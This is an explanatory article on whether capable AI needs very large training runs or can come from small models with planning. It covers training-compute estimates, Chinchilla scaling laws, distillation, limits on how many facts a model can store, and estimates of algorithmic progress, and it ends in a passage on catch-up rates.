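# Whether useful AI systems need very large training runs, or can be built from small models with planning and explicit objectives

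## What exactly is in dispute, and who holds which view?

Most of the AI systems that people now use for writing, programming and research began with one very large computation, called a training run. A developer takes a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and changes those numbers little by little until the network predicts an enormous quantity of text well. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI development, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knows of produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and cost about $490 million by Epoch AI's estimate.

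Many researchers, especially at the large laboratories, believe that very large training runs are what make AI systems capable. Others believe that much useful work, and perhaps general intelligence, can come from small learned models combined with planning. Planning means choosing actions by predicting their consequences and comparing them using an explicit objective, a function that scores outcomes. The two groups often misunderstand each other, partly because "scale" can refer to the size of a model, the size of its training run, or the amount of computation it does when someone uses it.

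### What a training run consists of

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and its size is how many it has. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures how wrong these predictions are. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, −log p is 0.69 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one hundredth. The training program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this on fresh text until the data run out. Afterwards the developer adapts the pretrained model to particular purposes such as conversation or code.

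Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in all this, and researchers count it in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). For language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, credits the approximation to Kaplan and colleagues, who published it in 2020. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains where the 6 comes from. Predicting one token, called the forward pass, takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. The backward pass then computes how the loss depends on each layer's parameters and on its inputs. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4N, for a total of 6N per token.

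The formula is a heuristic, and it fails for some networks. Convolutional image networks apply the same parameters at many places in a picture, so the formula underestimates the computation they need. It works well for large language models. For GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the 3.14 × 10^23 listed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

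A trained model runs only the forward pass, so its run-time compute, the computation it uses while working on a problem, is about 2N per token. Once it has processed three times as many tokens as its training data held, it has used as much compute in service as in training, since 2N × 3D = 6ND. A developer who expects heavy use therefore has a reason to keep N small, even if that requires a longer training run.

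### From one graphics chip to Grok 4

The smallest training run in this comparison produced a world model, a network that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) describe a world model with 15 million parameters that they could train in "a few hours" on a single GPU, the kind of chip used for most AI training. They do not name the GPU, so the compute has to be estimated. In such cases, Epoch AI multiplies the training time by the chip's peak speed and by a utilisation rate, the fraction of peak speed reached in practice. It suggests a rate of 0.4 for networks other than large language models. When the chip is unknown, it suggests using the average peak speed of chips in papers from the same year. The latest year in its table is 2021, with averages of 6.5 × 10^13 FLOP per second at 32-bit precision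 and 3.7 × 10^14 at 16-bit. If "a few hours" means three, these figures give between about 3 × 10^17 and 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP.

An independent programmer's rerun, posted on Hugging Face's *lewm-rs* page, took 318 minutes on one GPU, which by the same method gives 5 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP. Counting operations gives a lower figure of about 2 × 10^17. The part of the network that processes images has about 5 million parameters and cuts each frame into 256 patches, so one frame takes about 6 × 5 million × 256, or 7.7 × 10^9 FLOP. The total assumes that each of the rerun's 50,000 steps used the paper's batch size of 128 clips of four frames. Both checks are rough, and 10^18 is a reasonable middle value. If the GPU was a fast recent model, the figure could be a few times higher, but that matters little in a comparison that spans almost nine powers of ten.

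The next two examples, Chinchilla and GPT-4, are language models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI has published neither number for GPT-4 (2023), so Epoch AI uses hardware and training time to estimate 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure it labels low-precision. A reader can repeat the calculation with leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which give about 25,000 A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. With the average 16-bit speed for 2021 and a utilisation rate of 0.3, 95 days give 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. This doesn't independently confirm Epoch AI's estimate, which may well be based on the same leak.

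| Training run | Parameters | Training data | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 15 million | video from one simulated task | about 10^18 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion tokens | about 6 × 10^23 |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | undisclosed | about 2 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | undisclosed | undisclosed | about 5 × 10^26 |

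Grok 4's training run was about 24 times the size of GPT-4's, 850 times Chinchilla's, and 500 million times the small world model's. Epoch AI estimates the cost of Grok 4's run from 246 million hours on H100 chips at around two dollars an hour, but warns that the estimate relies on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. At the same hourly price, five hours on one chip would cost about ten dollars.

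A natural threshold for a "very large" training run is 10^25 FLOP, which is also used in the European Union's AI Act. In a list covering models up to about mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models above this threshold and 22 more that might be. Runs of this size become less exceptional every year. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that by about mid-2025 a single data center could repeat GPT-4's training more than twenty times a month.

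### A small model can come from a large run

Training compute depends on model size multiplied by the number of training tokens, so a developer can reduce one and increase the other while keeping compute the same. Gopher, an earlier language model from DeepMind, had 280 billion parameters and took 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Chinchilla's designers predicted that the same budget would produce a better model with a quarter of the parameters and four times the tokens. Chinchilla was trained this way with nearly the same compute as Gopher, and it outperformed Gopher.

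*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule that people took from the Chinchilla work, about 20 training tokens per parameter, but stresses that this ratio only minimizes loss for a fixed training budget. A developer who cares about the cost of running the model will use far more tokens per parameter, as Meta did with Llama 3. Among the models with known compute that Epoch AI uses to test its own estimates, the lowest entry for the Llama 3 family is 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. That figure fits the family's 8-billion-parameter model if it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. So a model that fits on a good laptop took more training compute than Chinchilla, which is almost nine times its size. It also took 60 times as much as the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which is about as large but used only 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

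Later small models have used even more training compute. Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is usually said to have been trained on 36 trillion tokens. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as Chinchilla's run but only a twelfth of GPT-4's. Models of up to about 10 billion parameters count as small today. A buyer can use a model's size to estimate what it will cost to run, but can infer almost nothing from it about how much compute went into training.

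### Four claims

Once size and training compute are apart, the dispute breaks into four claims, and a person can accept any one of them while rejecting the others:

- Systems that are useful for a narrow task need very large training runs.
- Systems with general ability need very large training runs.
- Developers can make capable small models without first making large ones.
- Scaling up language models is enough to reach human-level ability.

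Almost nobody argues that narrow tasks need very large training runs, and existing models are strong evidence against it. Epoch AI searched for publicly disclosed runs above 10^25 FLOP in audio generation, biology and game playing, and found none. It found no image generator above that threshold either; Stable Diffusion 3 reportedly took less than 10^23 FLOP. The exception is video, where Epoch AI believes that OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 crossed the threshold, but it infers this from the quality of their output and the resources of their developers, and marks both entries as speculative. Arguing for small models, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, who builds networks of a few million parameters for logic puzzles, calls reliance on huge models a trap. This criticism covers hard tasks as well as easy ones, so it goes further than denying that narrow tools need very large runs.

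The main disagreement is over general ability. The leading laboratories act on the view that it takes very large runs, and GPT-4, Grok 4 and most of the other models on Epoch AI's list are general assistants. The list is weaker evidence for this view than it appears, because Epoch AI found many of its candidates at the top of general leaderboards. For several models whose developers disclosed too little, it also inferred the compute from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2, so those entries cannot be used to show that more compute brings higher scores. On the same page, Epoch AI judges that o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, the small versions of OpenAI's reasoning models, probably fall below 10^25 FLOP, which counts against the laboratories' view.

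Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, holds that a small "cognitive core", a model that can reason but looks up most facts, could do much of what people want from a general system. His view concerns the size of the finished model and leaves open how large a training run or teacher model its makers would need.

Advocates of world models are less committed to small training runs than their opponents sometimes suppose. Maes and colleagues trained a separate network for each simulated task, on 10,000 or 20,000 recorded episodes, but they suggest pretraining on large and diverse video datasets in future work. One of them, Yann LeCun, shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun also promotes a plan called Tapestry, in which many countries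 would jointly train an open foundation model (a broad model that others can adapt) without sharing their data. His disagreement is therefore about what to train rather than about large training efforts as such.

Whether small models can do without large ones depends partly on distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) credits "Strong-to-Weak Distillation" for the performance of the family's small members, and adds that the method greatly reduced the resources needed to build them. If so, a full account of what it took to make a small Qwen3 model must include training its teacher. Jolicoeur-Martineau and the LeWorldModel team avoid this dependence by training their networks from scratch, but their systems solve puzzles or push blocks and do not converse. Epoch AI quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic,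 as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "was not trained in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model". If Amodei is right, a strong general model can do without a larger teacher. That does little to support the case for small runs, however, since Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

LeCun disputes the claim that scaling language models is enough for human-level ability. In remarks to Wired, repeated in The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, he grants that language models "are becoming really good at generating code" and expects them to become useful wherever code helps, but he denies that this will "lead to human-level intelligence at all". He also warned in an interview with The New York Times that the industry is heading toward a "dead end", according to a notice from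 NYU (2026). He left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI, a company that builds world models.

As evidence, LeCun said in a Paris talk reported by The Next Web that no car drives itself under all conditions, no robot keeps house, and no machine matches a ten-year-old or even a cat. These examples show a gap in physical skill, but not that more training on more kinds of data would fail to close it. For that claim, he relies on a further argument about how language models represent the world. His concession on code also matters, because people who judge progress by software rather than housework will get a very different impression of the same systems.

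The News International names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as laboratories that talk of reaching superintelligence by scaling language models, the view LeCun attacks. According to The Next Web, LeCun described Meta in 2025 as racing its rivals in the belief that scale alone would produce human-level AI. The first description is a reporter's summary and the second comes from a man explaining why he quit, so there is some reason to doubt that the laboratories think scale alone is enough.

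The way laboratories use their chips suggests a looser belief, one that values computation highly but does not require putting all of it into one ever larger pretraining run. Transformer reports how Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, explained why OpenAI had not trained a model with 10^27 FLOP. He estimated that the company had around 500,000 GPUs and that such a run would need 200,000 or more. That could have tied up about half of the stock for three months, which he said "would be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needs chips to serve its users and run experiments. OpenAI has meanwhile put extra run-time compute into reasoning models such as o1.

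Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who helped start the era of large language models, now describes a return to research after years in which the obvious step was to scale up the last recipe. He is hard to place in either camp, because someone can deny that scaling the current recipe is enough and still think that any better recipe will also need a great deal of compute.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

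*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the text people most often cite for the scaling side, though it takes no position on language models. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from reward, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argues that researchers design their methods as if the available computing power were fixed, so they build in human knowledge to save on computation. Over a slightly longer time than a typical project, computing becomes far cheaper, and a simpler method that can use the extra computation overtakes theirs.

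Sutton draws the pattern from four fields. In chess, a program using massive, deep search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, to the dismay of specialists in human strategy. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, with a program that combined search with a value function (an estimate of how good a position is) it had learned by playing itself. In speech recognition, statistical methods displaced hand-coded knowledge of words and phonemes, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

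Sutton writes that two methods, search and learning, seem to scale without limit. A large pretraining run is a form of learning. Planners use search, mostly at run time, and learning played little part in the chess program of 1997. Someone who wants to combine a small learned model with a powerful planner can therefore cite Sutton in support, as long as the planner improves with more computation. His essay favours heavy use of compute but leaves open whether a system should use it during training or at run time.

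Sutton's argument is harder to reconcile with designing the contents of a system by hand. He warns against building in simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents, because the world is too complex for them. This warning mostly doesn't apply to LeCun's world models, which learn their picture of the world from data. It applies more to an objective that a person writes down, at least where the goal is harder to state than "win the game". Sutton also acknowledges that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term", so a company that needs one narrow system working next year can accept his whole argument and still build a small, specialised model.

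## Why do larger training runs produce more capable models?

Sutton argued from history that methods able to use more computation eventually outperform others, but he didn't quantify how much a given amount of computation helps. Researchers have measured this for language models by fitting scaling laws to the results of many training runs. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, training data and training compute.

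### How to divide a training budget

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first widely used scaling laws for language models in 2020. They found that loss falls with model size along a power law, so each doubling in size cuts the loss by the same percentage. They also advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. The field moved in that direction, and by early 2022 the largest models had 280 and 530 billion parameters, but most of them were still trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

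Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, each by a factor of about 3.2 when the compute budget grows tenfold. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how large an adjustment each training step makes and which developers gradually lower over a run. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run and had treated some losses measured partway through, before the small final adjustments, as the results of shorter runs. This made shorter runs look worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length.

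Chinchilla, which was trained to test the new rule, answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while Gopher answered 60.0%. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, notes that these were the study's only two comparable runs at large scale, so the evidence for the rule comes mostly from much smaller models.

### A formula for loss

One of Hoffmann's three methods fits a single equation to all the runs:

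L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, however well trained. B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

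With unlimited text and compute, the data term for a model with 1 billion parameters shrinks to zero. The size term stays at 406.4/(10^9)^0.34, or 0.35, so the loss can't fall below 2.04. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, has a size term of 0.08 and a data term of 0.16. Its loss is 1.94, which the smaller model can't reach through more data alone.

A difference of 0.11 means that Chinchilla gives the actual next token a probability about 11% higher on average. Over a passage of 100 tokens, that advantage compounds to a factor of more than 40,000.

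The same arithmetic is kinder to an 8-billion-parameter model trained on as much text as the recent small models from Meta and Alibaba:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | unlimited | unlimited | 0.35 | 0 | 2.04 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 1.95 |
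| 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 1.93 |

So a developer can make a smaller model of the same quality by training it for longer, up to a point. By this formula, a model with fewer than about 3 billion parameters could not match Chinchilla however much text it was trained on. The comparison assumes the same text and training methods throughout, and it applies the formula to 70 times more tokens than Hoffmann's team used to fit it.

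The published constants are also unreliable. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from Hoffmann's plots and found that the equation fitted them badly and disagreed with the study's other two methods. Its margins of error were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, when Hoffmann's team had probably run fewer than 500. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the constants for publication had further biased the predictions. The refitted equation gave results compatible with the other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirms the advice to increase model size and training data together. The losses in the table are therefore useful as illustrations, but not precise enough for comparisons as close as 1.93 against 1.95. The equation's shape implies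 a floor on a small model's loss whatever the constants are, although nobody has trained a model on unlimited data to check that the shape holds.

### Why small models miss rare skills

The equation gives the size of a small model's shortfall but doesn't explain it. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) attributes the shortfall to competition between the tasks in the training data.

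Researchers first studied simple networks trained on a mixture of 32 artificial tasks, some common and some rare, where they could prove which features, or internal patterns, a network ought to keep. A feature's utility is how often its task appears multiplied by how much the feature reduces the error on that task. A network with room for N features does best by keeping the N with the highest utility. A narrow network therefore uses its room for the finer points of common tasks before the basics of a rare one. Training the networks up to ten times longer brought no improvement.

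Competition also disrupts learning, because all the tasks share the same parameters. A small network learns a little from a rare example, but the following steps on common tasks erase what it learned before the next rare example arrives. Huang and colleagues call this an "update-and-forget" loop. A larger network soon masters the common tasks, which then produce little error and only weak adjustments, so what it learned from the rare example survives and the next one can build on it. To isolate this effect, the researchers kept the total number of rare examples constant but delivered them in bigger batches at longer intervals. The longer gaps hurt narrow networks far more than wide ones.

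They then trained real language models of the open OLMo type, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They mixed in two invented tasks: comparing two items in a hidden ordering, and modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Both tasks were written in arbitrary tokens so that ordinary text could not teach them. The number of examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rarer. These models also solved examples held back from training, which shows that they had learned the rules, not just memorised answers.

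Measurements inside the networks fit the explanation. The researchers measured the overlap between the direction in which ordinary text pushed certain parameters and the direction the comparison task needed, with 0 meaning no interference. The overlap fluctuated widely around 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model and averaged almost exactly zero in the 1-billion-parameter model.

Smaller models also learned a task when the researchers raised its frequency in the training data, which they suggest could be a cheaper way to teach a particular skill than building a larger model. This helps developers who know in advance which skill matters. It is harder to do for a general assistant, because users will ask for thousands of rare skills, and increasing one skill's share of the data reduces the share left for the others.

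Huang and colleagues tested no models above 4 billion parameters and none trained far beyond the Chinchilla ratio, although developers now train most small models that way. Interference may also be only part of the explanation. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones* mentions a rival account from an MIT team, which ties scaling laws to how networks represent more concepts than their internal space has dimensions.

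### How many facts fit in a parameter

Model size limits factual knowledge more directly. A network can work out the sum of two numbers from a rule, but it has to store the year a particular museum opened. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that language models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, based on controlled experiments with synthetic facts. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. Morris and colleagues later estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter.

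*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) illustrates how much of a model's capacity a single fact uses. If a museum's founding year could be any of about 500 years, recording the right one takes 9 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, that uses four or five parameters, not counting whatever links the year to the museum's name. This capacity is an upper limit, which models reach only if they are trained on each fact many times. Lu and colleagues, whom Li cites, estimated that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

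Li also tested 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of correct answers by roughly the same number of percentage points. Newer models had no clear advantage over older ones of the same size. If factual recall had improved as quickly as performance on standard benchmarks, scores at a fixed size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Li measured a tenth of that increase, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

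Li concludes that reasoning and instruction-following can be compressed into ever fewer parameters, but obscure facts cannot. The result comes from a single-author preprint, and Li designed the questions to exclude anything a model could infer, so it is weak evidence about everyday knowledge. But it fits Karpathy's idea of a small cognitive core. A small model that can search a database does not need to remember facts such as a museum's opening date. It still needs to know enough to search for the right thing and recognise a wrong answer, and nobody has established how many parameters that takes.

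### Does lower loss make a model more useful?

Users can prefer a model with a much higher loss, because they don't experience loss directly. In an experiment that Türkoğlu describes, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model called InstructGPT on human examples and rankings of answers. Judges preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. For the largest version of InstructGPT, this extra training took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. The extra training mattered more than the difference in size because GPT-3 had plenty of ability that it failed to apply to what people asked.

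Nearly all developers now train their models to follow instructions, so current models make a fairer test. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks to a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers. The larger model scored 8.7 percentage points higher on average. Two of the larger models are of undisclosed size, and when the researchers replaced them with open models of known size, the gap was 7.2 points.

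The gap varied with the kind of question. It was 10.8 points on MedMCQA, where most questions test recall of a single fact, and 13.4 on MedBullets, which uses difficult clinical cases. It was only 1.3 points on PubMedQA, where the model reads a research abstract and judges whether it supports a claim. We would expect this pattern if small models mainly lack stored knowledge, since PubMedQA supplies the relevant text. But the evidence is weak, because PubMedQA scores have barely moved since 2023 and the test may no longer distinguish good models from better ones.

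Differences between small models were larger still. On questions from the United States medical licensing exam, Qwen 3.5 9B scored 91.9% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.5%, a gap of 24.4 points between models of almost the same size. Meta released the Llama model in July 2024 and Alibaba released the Qwen model in March 2026, so the gap mostly reflects 20 months of improvement in data and training methods. Qwen 3.5 9B scored within 2.8 points of Alibaba's flagship model. Judging by this exam, at least, a hospital that must run its software on its own machines would gain more from choosing the right small model than from access to a large one.

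But the exam's multiple-choice format understates the advantage of larger models. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the answer choices on the three benchmarks where this was possible, the average lead of larger models over smaller ones from the same family grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points, and it grew in all six pairs. Doctors' questions don't usually come with answer choices, so the second figure is probably closer to the difference in practice.

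Larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models that answer questions about images. The models came from four families and ranged from 1 billion to about 240 billion parameters. After splitting eight benchmarks into subtasks, they found that a smaller model beat a larger one from its own family by at least five questions in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. In one of the large reversals, Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters beat the 32-billion-parameter version by 22 points on a task that involves fitting a missing piece into a picture.

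These exceptions are real, but they do little to overturn the rule that larger models perform better. The largest model in each family was still the best or close to the best on most benchmarks. In 87% of the affected subtasks, accuracy rose and fell as models grew rather than declining steadily. Models in one family can also differ in their training data and in the component that processes images, so a poor result may come from how a developer built that model. Saxena and colleagues selected the cases from the same data they used to test them, and treat their significance tests as exploratory. They also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which many users would leave on.

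### Will small budgets catch up?

Suppose that a developer always divides the budget well between size and data. Loss then depends on training compute alone, and Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this version of the Chinchilla law:

L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^−0.155

Training can reduce only the part of the loss above 1.7. That part is 0.42 at 10^22 FLOP, 0.20 at 10^24 and 0.10 at 10^26. Each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves it, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

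Gundlach and colleagues turn these diminishing returns into a forecast. They imagine one developer who spends $1,000 on every training run and a frontier developer who starts at the same level and spends 3.6 times more each year. Better chips and better algorithms help both of them, raising what a dollar buys by a factor of 3.9 a year. A thousand dollars buys about 10^20 FLOP at the start, so after t years the gap in loss is:

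1070 × [(3.9^t × 10^20)^−0.155 − (14^t × 10^20)^−0.155]

With these numbers, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little more than three years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By year ten, the frontier developer is spending over 300,000 times as much as the small one for about half the peak advantage.

The evidence for this forecast is mixed so far. Among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use, the best have moved closer to the overall leaders on a harder version of MMLU. But a model that is cheap to use may have been expensive to train, and some cheap models learned from expensive ones. When Gundlach's team compared models by parameter count, their closest available proxy for training cost, the gap appeared to be constant or widening. The forecast also assumes that small developers get every algorithmic improvement for free, but large laboratories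 keep some of theirs secret.

A deeper objection is that small differences in loss may matter a great deal. Gundlach's team concede this themselves: only a tiny share of text involves arithmetic, so a model that learns arithmetic barely lowers its average loss. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, make the point for long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole task, then the number of steps it can complete with probability s is:

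H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has an even chance of completing 693. The two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether size helps in this way by giving each model a list of words with a number attached to each, then asking it to keep a running total as the words came up one at a time. This simple task needed no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models (4 billion parameters) were nearly perfect on the first step. Larger models nevertheless kept the total correct for many more turns, although even the best, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Averaging over several attempts by a smaller model did not produce the same gain.

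Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), from Gundlach's own group, largely accept the objection in a follow-up paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. They prove that developers with small budgets eventually catch up on any score that has a ceiling, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. On a measure without a ceiling, they catch up only if the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The length of task a model can complete grows faster than that, so the frontier developer keeps its lead there.

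The right measure depends on the buyer. A chess program on a cheap phone can beat any human, so someone who wants only that gains nothing from more computing power. But a buyer who wants to delegate a month of programming instead of a week has reason to pay for the largest model available. Much of the disagreement over whether useful AI needs very large training runs comes from people having different uses in mind.

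Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a model's error rate through pretraining alone takes about 90 times the training compute and doubles the length of task the model can finish. If compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms multiply its effect by 2.8 each year, a 90-fold increase in effective compute takes about 20 months. But METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, found that this length doubled about every seven months up to 2025, and its later measurements show a faster pace.

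Part of the difference probably comes from reasoning before answering. In the running-total experiment, DeepSeek-V3 failed to complete four steps when it had to answer immediately, while R1, a version of the same model trained to reason, completed more than 100. Models that could see their own earlier mistakes also became more likely to make new ones. Extra size did not fix this problem, but it disappeared in models that worked through each step before answering.

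## How fast does the compute needed for a given ability fall?

The forecast in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* depends partly on algorithmic progress, which researchers measure as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed score. At 3x a year, a given score takes a third of the compute after one year and a ninth after two. If progress is fast enough, a developer with little money can wait until an ability no longer needs a very large training run. The term "algorithmic progress" is slightly misleading, because the measurements also include the effect of better training data.

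### Three estimates

The standard estimate is about 3x a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, derived it from the published results of about 230 language models that appeared between 2012 and 2023. They took the Chinchilla formula for loss and let each year of progress act like an increase in parameters and training tokens:

N_eff = N × e^(a × (Y − Y0))

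D_eff = D × e^(b × (Y − Y0))

Y is the year a model appeared, Y0 is a reference year, and a and b are rates the researchers fitted to the results. A recent model then behaves like an older one with more parameters, trained on more text. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

The estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out gains from instruction training and reasoning. It also assumes that all developers at a given date are equally skilled. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by one of the researchers behind the estimate, cites Parker Whitfill's argument that this assumption could cause the estimate to overstate the growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

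A year later, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a capability score that combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They split each model's score into two parts:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k measures how much a model's score rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of its algorithms and data. The estimate of k, which averaged 0.168, comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation differ in size but share a training recipe. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

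The answer depends heavily on k, because if extra compute adds little capability, more of the observed improvement must come from algorithms. Using only the Llama 2 models gives 4x a year, using only the Llama 3.1 models gives 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x. The estimate of k rests on twelve models from one company, which is weak evidence for a number that affects the answer this much.

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures a different quantity, the speed at which later developers catch up with a score that someone has already reached. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several score thresholds, he fitted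 a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them. The median fall in the compute needed was 16x a year, and an average weighted by Scher's own judgement of the thresholds was 57x.

Each line is based on two to eight models, and the slopes range from 2x to 30,000x a year. A slope can be implausibly steep if the first model on the line used far more compute than it needed. Grok 4 passed a score of 65 in July 2025 with a training run of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp passed it twelve weeks later with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. When Scher included models with less certain compute estimates, such as Grok 4, the line for that score fell by a factor of two billion a year.

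Rohin Shah, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that the main results also depended on such models. Scher removed the two that Shah had named, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1. The weighted average dropped to 44x but the median stayed at 16x, and Shah withdrew the objection. His other objections are harder to answer. Developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to run time, where this method doesn't count it.

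Scher's overall estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls 20x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. Shah agreed that 3x is too low for catch-up. The Epoch AI review estimates about 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x.

### From GPT-4's run to a hundredth of the size

If the rate r stays constant, the time it takes for the compute requirement to fall from C0 to C1 is:

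t = ln(C0 / C1) / ln(r)

Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A run of 10^23 FLOP would be 200 times smaller, and about a third the size of GPT-3's training run.

| Estimate | Yearly fall | Years until 10^23 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3x | 4.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6x | 3.0 |
| Scher, median | 16x | 1.9 |
| Scher, weighted average | 60x | 1.3 |

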